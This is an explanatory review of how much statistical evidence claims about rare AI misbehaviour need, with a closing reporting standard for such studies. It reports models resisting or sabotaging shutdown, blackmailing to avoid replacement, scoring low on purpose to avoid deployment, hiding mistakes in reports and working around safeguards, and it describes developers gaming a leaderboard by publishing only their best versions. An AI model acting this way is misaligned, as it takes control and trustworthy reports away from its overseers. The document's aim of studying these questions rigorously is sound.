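The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, these figures imply about 6.5 mistakes per paper. The number of serious mistakes is less certain. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as serious and the human reviewers rated 86, but both rated only 62 of the same mistakes as serious.

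The number of mistakes a checker flagged in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase. However, the hand-checked flags came from only 60 papers, too few to show whether the checker was equally accurate on old and new papers.

Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore choices of experimental design. A paper that reported only the best of 40 patterns tried on 20 failures could therefore pass, as long as its arithmetic was correct.

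### Smaller audits and earlier warnings

*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covered 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, about 6.5% of the studies in that field. The average reproducibility score was 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.56. This interval accounts only for chance in the selection of papers, not for bias in the raters' judgements, which the audit acknowledges is possible.

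There is less evidence on safety evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of these evaluations, includes an audit of ten models. The interval for the correlation between a model's capability and the success of attacks on it included zero. This is unsurprising, because with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against treating academic attack papers or companies' safety reports as an unbiased census of failures. Researchers may report more failures in some models because those models are easier to test.

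In 2020, Dallas Card and colleagues used published results to estimate the statistical power of typical language-processing experiments and concluded that underpowered experiments were common. On several tasks in GLUE, then a popular benchmark, the test sets were too small for most attempted comparisons with the best existing model. Miller published advice on power analysis in 2024. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, asks researchers to justify their sample size, state the smallest effect they could detect and explain how they handled multiple comparisons.

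Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes the model look more accurate than it is. In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan listed 17 scientific fields where reviewers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. In a case study on predicting civil wars, they corrected the errors and found that complex models no longer beat ordinary logistic regression. The count of 294 papers can't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had already found it. They later worked with other researchers on REFORMS, a checklist for scientific papers that use machine learning.

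### The re-analysis of min-p sampling

A re-analysis of a single paper can show how much its conclusions depend on statistical choices. One such re-analysis concerns a dispute over how language models pick words. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called the *temperature* makes unlikely words more likely, which makes the text more varied but less coherent. *Top-p sampling* counteracts this by drawing only from the most likely words, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p.

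*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed an alternative called *min-p sampling*, which keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely word has a probability of 40%, min-p keeps every word with a probability of at least 4%.

The paper was among the 20 highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025. Part of its evidence was a survey in which 54 people rated AI-written stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The stories were generated at three temperatures, each with a low-diversity and a high-diversity setting. The reviewed version stated that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p in all settings, with a p-value below 0.05.

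In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) examined the survey data and found that Nguyen and colleagues had left out a third of the scores, those for stories from plain sampling, which keeps every word. Nguyen and colleagues had also obtained their p-value by pooling all the settings in a single test, which can show that min-p is better on average but not that it is better in every setting. The low-diversity settings used a very restrictive version of top-p, whose diversity scores were only 1.8 to 2.4 out of 10.

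Schaeffer and colleagues focused on the high-diversity setting, partly because the original authors had publicly called the other one experimental. They ran 12 separate tests of whether min-p scored higher than each alternative, with these one-sided p-values:

| Comparison | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, min-p against plain sampling | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
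| Quality, min-p against top-p | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Diversity, min-p against plain sampling | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
| Diversity, min-p against top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni method lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and only one p-value is below that. Holm's method also finds one significant result, and Benjamini–Hochberg finds two. The claim that min-p is better in every comparison would require all 12 tests to be significant, but the largest p-value is 0.378.

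However, min-p may have a small advantage that most of the tests were too weak to detect. Its average score was higher in all 12 comparisons, and if it had no advantage, we would expect only 0.6 significant results on average. The tests are not independent, though, since the same people gave all the ratings. The low-diversity setting is harder to reconcile with the original claim, because plain sampling scored higher than min-p in four of the six comparisons there.

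The critics also objected that min-p had received more tuning. Trying more settings gives a method more chances to score high by luck. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, they ran 18 models with many settings of each method, then compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. Schaeffer's 2025 blog post, also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 models and that top-p did better for the other three. After the critics corrected the prompt format, min-p did better for two models. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) recalls that a labmate could make almost any method look best by not controlling for tuning.

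In another of the original tests, a language model compared stories from different methods with stories from plain sampling. Min-p's best win rate, 56.5%, was the highest of 39 runs that Nguyen and colleagues list in their appendix. They also list a second run with the same settings and a different random seed. Its win rate was 52.9%, with an interval that includes 50%. Regression to the mean would produce such a drop, though this one could be chance.

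Nguyen and colleagues have since added the missing scores to their paper and withdrawn a claim, which reviewers had praised, that 54,000 software projects used min-p. They still conclude that min-p is better. They added a second survey because the software in the first had applied the temperature after removing unlikely words, which weakens both min-p and top-p. They say the new survey reinforces the original findings, and they cite independent replications of their benchmark results. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that in the new data, min-p wins only under conditions where it scores lower than it does under other conditions.

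Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues compare methods at the same temperature, because users often choose a specific temperature. At temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B answered 18.4% of the GSM8K problems correctly with min-p and only 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, it answered 35.2% correctly with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. Min-p can therefore be much better for someone who wants a high temperature, but someone who just wants correct answers can use the lower temperature, where min-p did no better than top-p.

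### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers can also benefit from luck by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*. If two models have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that the first wins is

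1 / (1 + 10^((s₂ − s₁)/400))

The study used data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Developers could test private versions and choose which one to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will usually be too high. If each score has a standard error σ and the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5σ too high, the best of 27 about 2σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ.

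Singh and colleagues give inconsistent estimates of this effect. They write in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. They also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. As the paper discloses, most of the researchers worked at Cohere or its research lab, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

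LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew scores from bell curves with an arbitrary spread. LMArena, which runs the site, puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical copies would be about 14 points too high.

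LMArena also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. Each interval extended roughly 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between their scores is unremarkable. The critics' point was that the same gap was enough to move a model past four competitors.

An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the versions a developer tests may really differ in quality, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help find the best one. This is a fair objection to counting the whole gain as bias. Even so, readers need to know when they are comparing the best of 27 versions with another company's only attempt. The blogger Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for not addressing this. He argued that letting companies hide their lower scores encourages them to game the leaderboard and keeps useful information from the public.

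LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and it promised to state this policy explicitly. It also promised that if more than ten versions were in testing at once, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Adding new votes to the old ones reduces the bias, but counting only the new votes would remove it. For example, if a score was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new ones to the total would reduce the error to about 7 points.

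Selecting the best version would distort a safety test even more. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions on 2,000 prompts each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 1%. The version with the fewest failures will have about 12 on average, for a measured failure rate of about 0.6%.

### Conference checklists

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces the guidelines for answering it. Authors should answer "yes" if at least the experiments behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should explain what variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether they used the standard deviation or the standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as negative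 error rates.

This last warning covers the Wald interval's negative lower limits, but not its other faults when failures are few. The guidelines for this question also don't cover multiple comparisons. A checklist for language-processing conferences includes an item on whether papers make clear if a result is an average, a maximum or a single run, which could help expose selective reporting.

Authors can decline to report error bars if they give a reason. *Rollout Cards* (2026) explains that part of its analysis regrades existing records by fixed rules, so repeating it would give the same result. That is true for those records, but a different sample could give different results.

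There is little evidence that such checklists improve statistical practice. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that at NeurIPS 2019, which used an early version, authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of papers. The share of papers with code rose from under half to nearly three quarters that year, but the conference had also introduced a policy encouraging authors to share code. Checklists do not seem to have solved the problem, since Bean and colleagues found a low share of papers with statistics even though several of the conferences they audited used checklists for part of the period. To measure the effect of checklists, researchers would have to compare similar papers from before and after a conference introduced one.

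### What the audits imply for studies of rare failures

The general audits are a good reason not to assume that a paper on rare failures has dealt with uncertainty unless it shows how. They don't show that most such papers reach wrong conclusions. For example, the main conclusion of the vision study that Klein and colleagues re-analysed held up.

We also can't assume that the 16% figure applies to safety research. About 8% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed concerned alignment, or roughly 36 papers. Even if a similar share of those, six papers, used statistics, the 95% interval for the share in similar papers would run from about 6% to 33%.

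Re-analyses give even less information about how common mistakes are, because the two studies re-analysed were not chosen at random. Researchers looked closely at min-p because they had come to doubt it, and Graham and colleagues re-analysed error-incoherence because they questioned what it measures.

Missing statistics probably do more harm when failures are few. If a model gets 70% of 2,000 independent questions right, readers can calculate that the margin of error is about two percentage points. But they can't judge a pattern reported among 20 failures without knowing how many patterns the researchers looked for.

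An audit of papers on rare failures could take a random sample of those whose conclusions rest on fewer than 50 failures. Two people would independently record how the researchers found and checked the failures, what they used as the denominator and how many patterns they tested. If the auditors found no unsupported conclusions in 100 papers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. The auditors would also need the original data wherever they could get it. The reviewed min-p paper left out a third of its survey scores without saying so, and nobody could have discovered this from the paper alone.

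## What an alignment conclusion from rare behaviour requires

A study can avoid all the statistical mistakes that auditors look for and still reach a conclusion about alignment that its data don't support. Often the evidence supports a modest claim, but the conclusion is much stronger.

### Five claims of rising strength

Suppose an AI agent does office tasks and writes a short report after each one. In one report, it leaves out that it deleted the wrong file. A researcher might use this case to support any of five claims:

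1. The model can write a report that hides its own mistake.
2. It does so at a certain rate, such as once in 1,000 tasks.
3. It does so more often than the previous model.
4. It does so for a particular reason, such as an instruction to keep reports short.
5. It has a stable goal that nobody intended, such as keeping people from learning about its mistakes.

One case establishes only the first claim, provided someone has checked that the model deleted the file and that the report omits the deletion. To estimate a rate, the researcher needs a known number of runs on tasks from a stated population and a grader with known error rates. To compare two models, they have to test both on the same tasks with the same grader. To show a cause, they have to change only the suspected cause and see whether the omissions become more or less common.

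A stable goal is the hardest to establish, because it should affect behaviour in situations that have little in common except an opportunity to serve the goal. A model that aims to hide its mistakes should be inclined to alter a log or blame a colleague, even when its instructions are clear. A high failure rate in one situation does not establish such a goal. Graham and colleagues examined a model that seemed to have adopted Hitler's persona after other researchers trained it on harmless-looking facts matching his biography. It often named Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but it was just as likely to name him when a user asked "Who am I?"

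Researchers don't have to establish the claims in this order. An experiment can show what causes a behaviour in the laboratory even when nobody knows how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### What three failures can tell

Suppose the agent has now made mistakes in three reports, and all three make its work look better than it was. A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly this favours a steady tendency over random slips:

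likelihood ratio = P(data if there is a steady tendency) / P(data if the errors are random slips)

Assume that a random slip is equally likely to make the work look better or worse, and that under a steady tendency 90% of errors make it look better. If the three cases are independent, the ratio is

(0.9 / 0.5)³ ≈ 5.8

To update a prior belief, we multiply its odds by this ratio. A researcher who initially gave the steady tendency a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, would now have odds of 5.8 to 99, or about 5.6%. Raising the probability above 50% would take eight independent cases, all in the same direction.

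Now suppose the three reports came from variants of one prompt that differ only in the file names. If some detail of the shared wording determines the direction of the error, it does so in all three cases. They then count as one case, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and the probability rises from 1% to only 1.8%.

The ratio also depends on whether the researcher predicted the direction. If three errors that made the work look worse would have seemed just as interesting, the hypothesis is "a steady tendency in one direction or the other". For independent cases, the ratio is then (0.9³ + 0.1³) / (2 × 0.5³), or about 2.9. For variants of one prompt, it is exactly 1, because the errors would all go in the same direction under either hypothesis, so the three cases provide no evidence for a tendency.

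Even the assumption about random slips needs checking. Forgetting to mention a mistake is probably easier than inventing one, so most innocent errors might make the work look better. If 70% of them do, the ratio for three independent cases falls from 5.8 to 2.1.

The researcher also cannot pick the three cases from a larger set. Suppose the model made 20 errors, and 12 made its work look better while 8 made it look worse. That full set is about 340 times as likely under random slips as under the 90% tendency. It is only 1.5 times as likely under a weak tendency of 60% as under random slips, so the errors hardly distinguish those two explanations.

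Even a large ratio would not show that the model has a goal, because an instruction to keep reports short could also bias the errors consistently in one direction.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns behaviour that was not rare. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the shutdown script.

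*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises tests in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told the model to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers clarified that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

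Some press coverage inferred a motive from a rate. In May 2025, Small Wars Journal (2025) reported an early result, 79 acts of sabotage by o3 in 100 runs, as a sign of "a dangerous capacity for self-preservation". A count of 79 in 100 gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 86%, so the rate in this scenario was well established, but the motive was not.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated it in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They suspected that the model had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and didn't know which came first. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, with 1,000 runs of each version:

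| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

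The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately running the command as non-compliance, including trying to save work first. Gemini sometimes did nothing because it took inaction to be the right way to accept the shutdown, so the clarified instructions also told it to keep running the command.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested another explanation, that it was treating the warning as part of a puzzle. This possibility appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs with no advance instruction and in 89% of those with an instruction to allow shutdown. Although the share rose, the number of non-compliant runs that mentioned a puzzle fell from roughly 310 to 140, because there were only about 160 non-compliant runs with the instruction, compared with about 930 without it.

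Palisade's follow-up experiments also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own test and confirmed that they worked less well. It concluded that behaviour this sensitive to wording is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, though a mild preference remains possible. It did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently.

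*Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication by BlueDot, tested o4-mini with Palisade's software. The model resisted in 15 of 100 runs when the system prompt told it to allow shutdown, and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. The drop is clear, but BlueDot reports the second rate with a standard error of 0.0 and concludes that the new instructions "fully" eliminate resistance. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as about 3%.

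Thorstad gives three further reasons for caution: the task involved no serious harm, the evidence came from a single study of a single task, and most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. The last point holds when the instruction is in the user's message, but BlueDot reports that Palisade found o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of runs when the instruction was in the system prompt.

Critics of Google DeepMind's explanation mostly accept its data. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader argued that the experiment showed *instrumental convergence*, the idea that capable systems will tend to resist shutdown because staying on is useful for almost any goal. On this view, an explicit instruction outweighs the model's reasons for resisting but doesn't remove them, and developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find.

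One of the researchers replied that self-preservation can be narrow, where a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the task a user has just given it, or general, where training has made the model seek to preserve itself across tasks. He thought the narrow form explained all the results. The reader answered that the danger is much the same if a model concludes anew in every session that staying on is useful. They ultimately disagreed about whether developers can reliably control a model's goals with instructions. The researcher thought that if they can, the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid.

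Another reader objected that the original instructions were not very ambiguous, since a person told during a maths quiz to let someone take their pen would not hide it. The researchers instead compared the test to an escape room, where a player told that picking up a key will end the game might reasonably think this is part of the puzzle.

Clarified instructions would produce full compliance whether they removed a confusion or overrode a real but weak preference for staying on, so that result does not distinguish the two explanations. The version with shutdown after the task is more informative because it contained no instruction about priorities. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, yet all three models complied. This is good evidence that the conflict with the task caused most of the resistance. But it is one scenario, and a reader pointed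 to an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement even though they had no explicit goal.

### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, often makes claims its methods can't support. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as evidence that she could combine words creatively, without working out how often such combinations would arise by chance.

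The psychologist Herbert Terrace started as an enthusiast and systematically recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting many of the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign string of repeated requests for an orange.

One anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues criticise comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model was widely said to have hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model, and OpenAI did not publish the full prompts. The story shows that GPT-4 could produce a deceptive message, but not how often it would do so or that it came up with the plan itself.

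Missing controls are a second problem. One study told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and, when they did, presented the result as a warning about models that hide their abilities. The result is equally consistent with models following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest controls with the same structure but a harmless subject. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If it wavers between the two desserts, then wavering between a task and a shutdown order may have little to do with survival.

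They also object to words such as "pretending", which imply beliefs and intentions that the experiments have not established. This criticism seems weaker to the extent that a study is about deception. By their own definition, a deceiver misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, so researchers can hardly study deception without asking what the model represents as true. Researchers can still describe what the model did before interpreting it.

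Anecdotes and missing controls are less of a problem when the claim is only that a safeguard can fail. If a developer states that a model never blackmails anyone, one verified case refutes that claim, however contrived the scenario. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal such risks, but object when readers treat them as evidence of a general tendency.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts much of the criticism but maintains that the experiments point to concerning behaviour, and it proposes monitoring incidents from real use. This addresses the complaint that the scenarios are contrived. But publicly reported incidents are a selected sample from an unknown number of runs, so they can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

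### Experiments on causes

The most thorough response to the criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues also work. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 scenarios, including one in which an assistant could hide a message recommending its replacement. They preregistered their research questions and analysis, randomly varied 12 features of the scenarios, and collected 628,653 runs.

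Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to revise them until some appeared. Revising scenarios this way can make regression to the mean look like a real effect. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs each version 100 times. The worst version will have about three failures on average. If the researcher then removes the threat from that version and runs it another 100 times, the model will fail about once, so the threat will appear to have tripled the failure rate when it had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each revision on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, rather than only on the combination most likely to cause misbehaviour.

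Six of the 12 features were strategic, meaning they would matter to a model pursuing its own goals. Examples are a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goals and those of the humans. The other six included the date and instructions to consult people. For most of the 17 models with usable results, strategic features accounted for 30% to 70% of the variation that the 12 features explained. Goal conflicts and instructions to pursue a goal raised the rate of misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect.

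The models misbehaved about as often whether or not the misbehaviour would achieve anything. This is some evidence that they weren't calculating consequences, although the scenarios made the threats and conflicts more obvious than whether misbehaviour would work.

A model's motive can remain unclear even when the cause of its failures is known. In one scenario, the model was asked to send an urgent email opposing a decision about buying computer chips, and failing to send it counted as misbehaviour. Three recent Claude models practically never failed without a goal conflict, but often did with one. In the transcripts, they were often asking the user for clarification, which might be a sensible reaction to a tense situation.

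UK AISI's paper on the study avoids the term "misaligned behaviour" and states that it provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about scheming. The institute's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, concludes that earlier one-off cases are "in part indicative of genuine misalignment", while acknowledging that many questions remain open. The experiments better support the paper's more cautious account, since they show which features change behaviour but not why.

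*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) gives an example of how an apparent motive can disappear. Researchers told models that scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would prevent their deployment. Deliberately or not, DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence about wanting to determine whether the model could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After the researchers removed this sentence and revised the documentation, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3.

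The post probably goes too far in concluding that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores. The revision also moved the rule about deployment to a less prominent place, with a note that models would not see it during the test, so the models may have paid less attention to the rule as well as understood the request better. *Why did my model do that?* notes that it is generally hard to know what a changed prompt changes, and recommends combining several methods that are unlikely to share the same weakness.

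### Rare behaviour in system cards

AI companies report misbehaviour in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it monitored the model's use inside the company and found rare cases where the model worked around safeguards. In an automated audit, the model behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5.

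The cases found by monitoring show that the behaviour can occur. The audit lets us compare models, but only on scenarios chosen for testing, so we can't use its results to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. "Rare" can also describe very different rates. Three cases in 1,000 sessions would give a 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.87%, while three in ten million would give an interval about 10,000 times lower.

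An earlier risk report by Anthropic describes a model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and rare cases of active obfuscation by previous versions of the model. The company still judged the overall risk very low, partly because it did not believe that this willingness made seriously harmful actions much more likely. A low failure rate alone can't support that judgement, which also depends on whether the model would act against people's wishes when no task requires it, and on how much harm it could do.

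When a test finds no cases, a report should state how many it could have missed. These are the upper bounds for several clean results, assuming independent runs and perfect detection:

| Test | Runs | How a case would be detected | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro, clarified instructions | 1,000 | The model's next action | 0.3% |
| Google DeepMind: o3 and o4-mini, clarified instructions | 500 each | The model's next action | 0.6% |
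| BlueDot: o4-mini, clarified instructions | 100 | A file created when the model interferes | 3% |
| Williams and colleagues: new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 | About 700,000 | Automated audit | 0.0004% |

The first three bounds apply only to one scenario with particular instructions. The fourth applies to a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But if the audit flagged only one case in seven, the fourth bound would rise to 0.003%, the threshold Williams and colleagues preregistered.

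### When a model recognises a test

A clean result may not carry over to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model has no failures in 1,000 test runs but recognises 98.9% of them as tests, the lowest share that GPT-5.2 recognised when classifying transcripts of traditional tests. Only the other 11 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation would be 24%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000 runs.

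This is a worst case. Summerfield and colleagues point out that identifying a test transcript when asked is different from noticing a test while taking part in it, and that a model that notices may not change its behaviour. But some models mention unprompted that they may be in a test. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, recent Claude models did this most often, which makes those models' results harder to interpret.

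Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. Gemini seems to have resisted shutdown partly because it treated the warning as a puzzle. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Google DeepMind's tests of whether coding agents would sabotage their safeguards. A commenter on it recalls a model that thought it was in a test of its ability to deceive, and that it should pass. Researchers therefore can't correct a clean or an alarming result by simply assuming that the real rate is higher or lower.

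A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. More realistic tests help with this, as does comparing failure rates between runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that look most like tests may also provoke the most misbehaviour. Monitoring after release avoids much of the problem but finds failures only after they have happened in real use. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

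### Precaution and proof

If one failure could be catastrophic, waiting for a statistically significant result may be reckless. In the example of the three reports, three independent errors in the predicted direction have a one-sided p-value of 0.125, which is not significant, but they can still justify a delay.

Suppose that delaying a release to investigate would cost $1 million, and that a steady tendency to hide mistakes would cause $100 million of harm if nobody found it. If the investigation were certain to find a real tendency and prevent the harm, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of such a tendency was above 1%. If it would succeed only half the time, the threshold would be 2%. Three independent cases gave a probability of 5.6%, which is above both thresholds. Three variants of one prompt gave 1.8%, which is above only the first. Whether the cases are independent can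 therefore change the decision, even when the decision doesn't require proof of a tendency.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers should not accept weaker evidence of scheming because its consequences could be terrible. They say that letting the stakes influence how researchers read the data encourages groupthink and could damage the field's credibility. Researchers can still take precautions if they let the stakes affect how probable scheming must be before they act, but not their estimate of that probability. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that some findings are urgent enough to publish before every control is in place.

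Precaution also has drawbacks. If the assumed harm is large enough, the same calculation can justify almost any restriction based on almost any anecdote. Thorstad argues that some technical methods for making AI systems accept shutdown considerably reduce the systems' performance, so developers need to know whether the problem is serious enough to justify using these methods. Repeated false alarms may also make people less willing to act on a real one.

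Unsupported reassurance can do at least as much damage. A developer might conclude that a model is safe after 1,000 test runs without a failure, even though deployment will involve billions of runs. Or it might dismiss a harmful act as confusion. Google DeepMind attributes the shutdown results to misunderstood instructions but still considers them a legitimate concern, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions can cause serious accidents without any goal of its own. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that people tend to under-react to a real warning while its cause is ambiguous. Careful controls would make such a warning harder to dismiss.

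How much evidence a developer needs also depends on how it plans to respond. One verified case of an agent deleting the wrong files is enough to restrict its permissions, since doing so is easy, reversible and useful whatever the cause. Retraining the model requires some idea of the cause, because training could otherwise hide the mistakes better, for example by shortening the model's reports. Announcing that the model has a hidden goal should require the strongest evidence, but a developer can pause a dangerous deployment long before it has that evidence.

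### A reporting standard

A study of rare misbehaviour should publish the evidence for the strongest claim it makes, along with the evidence for any weaker claims it relies on:

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | The full transcript and prompts, the model version, any human help, and who verified the case |
| It occurs at a certain rate | The population of items, the numbers of items and runs, how the researchers found the cases and when they stopped, the grader's error rates, and a confidence interval or upper bound |
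| It differs between models | Results for each model on the same items with the same grader, the amount of searching done on each, and an interval for the difference |
| It has a particular cause | What the researchers changed, what else may have changed with it, the control condition, fresh runs of both versions, and how many other changes they tried |
| It reflects a stable unintended goal | Predictions made in advance for several unrelated situations, all the results including failed predictions, repeated runs, tests of innocent explanations, and any signs that the model recognised a test |
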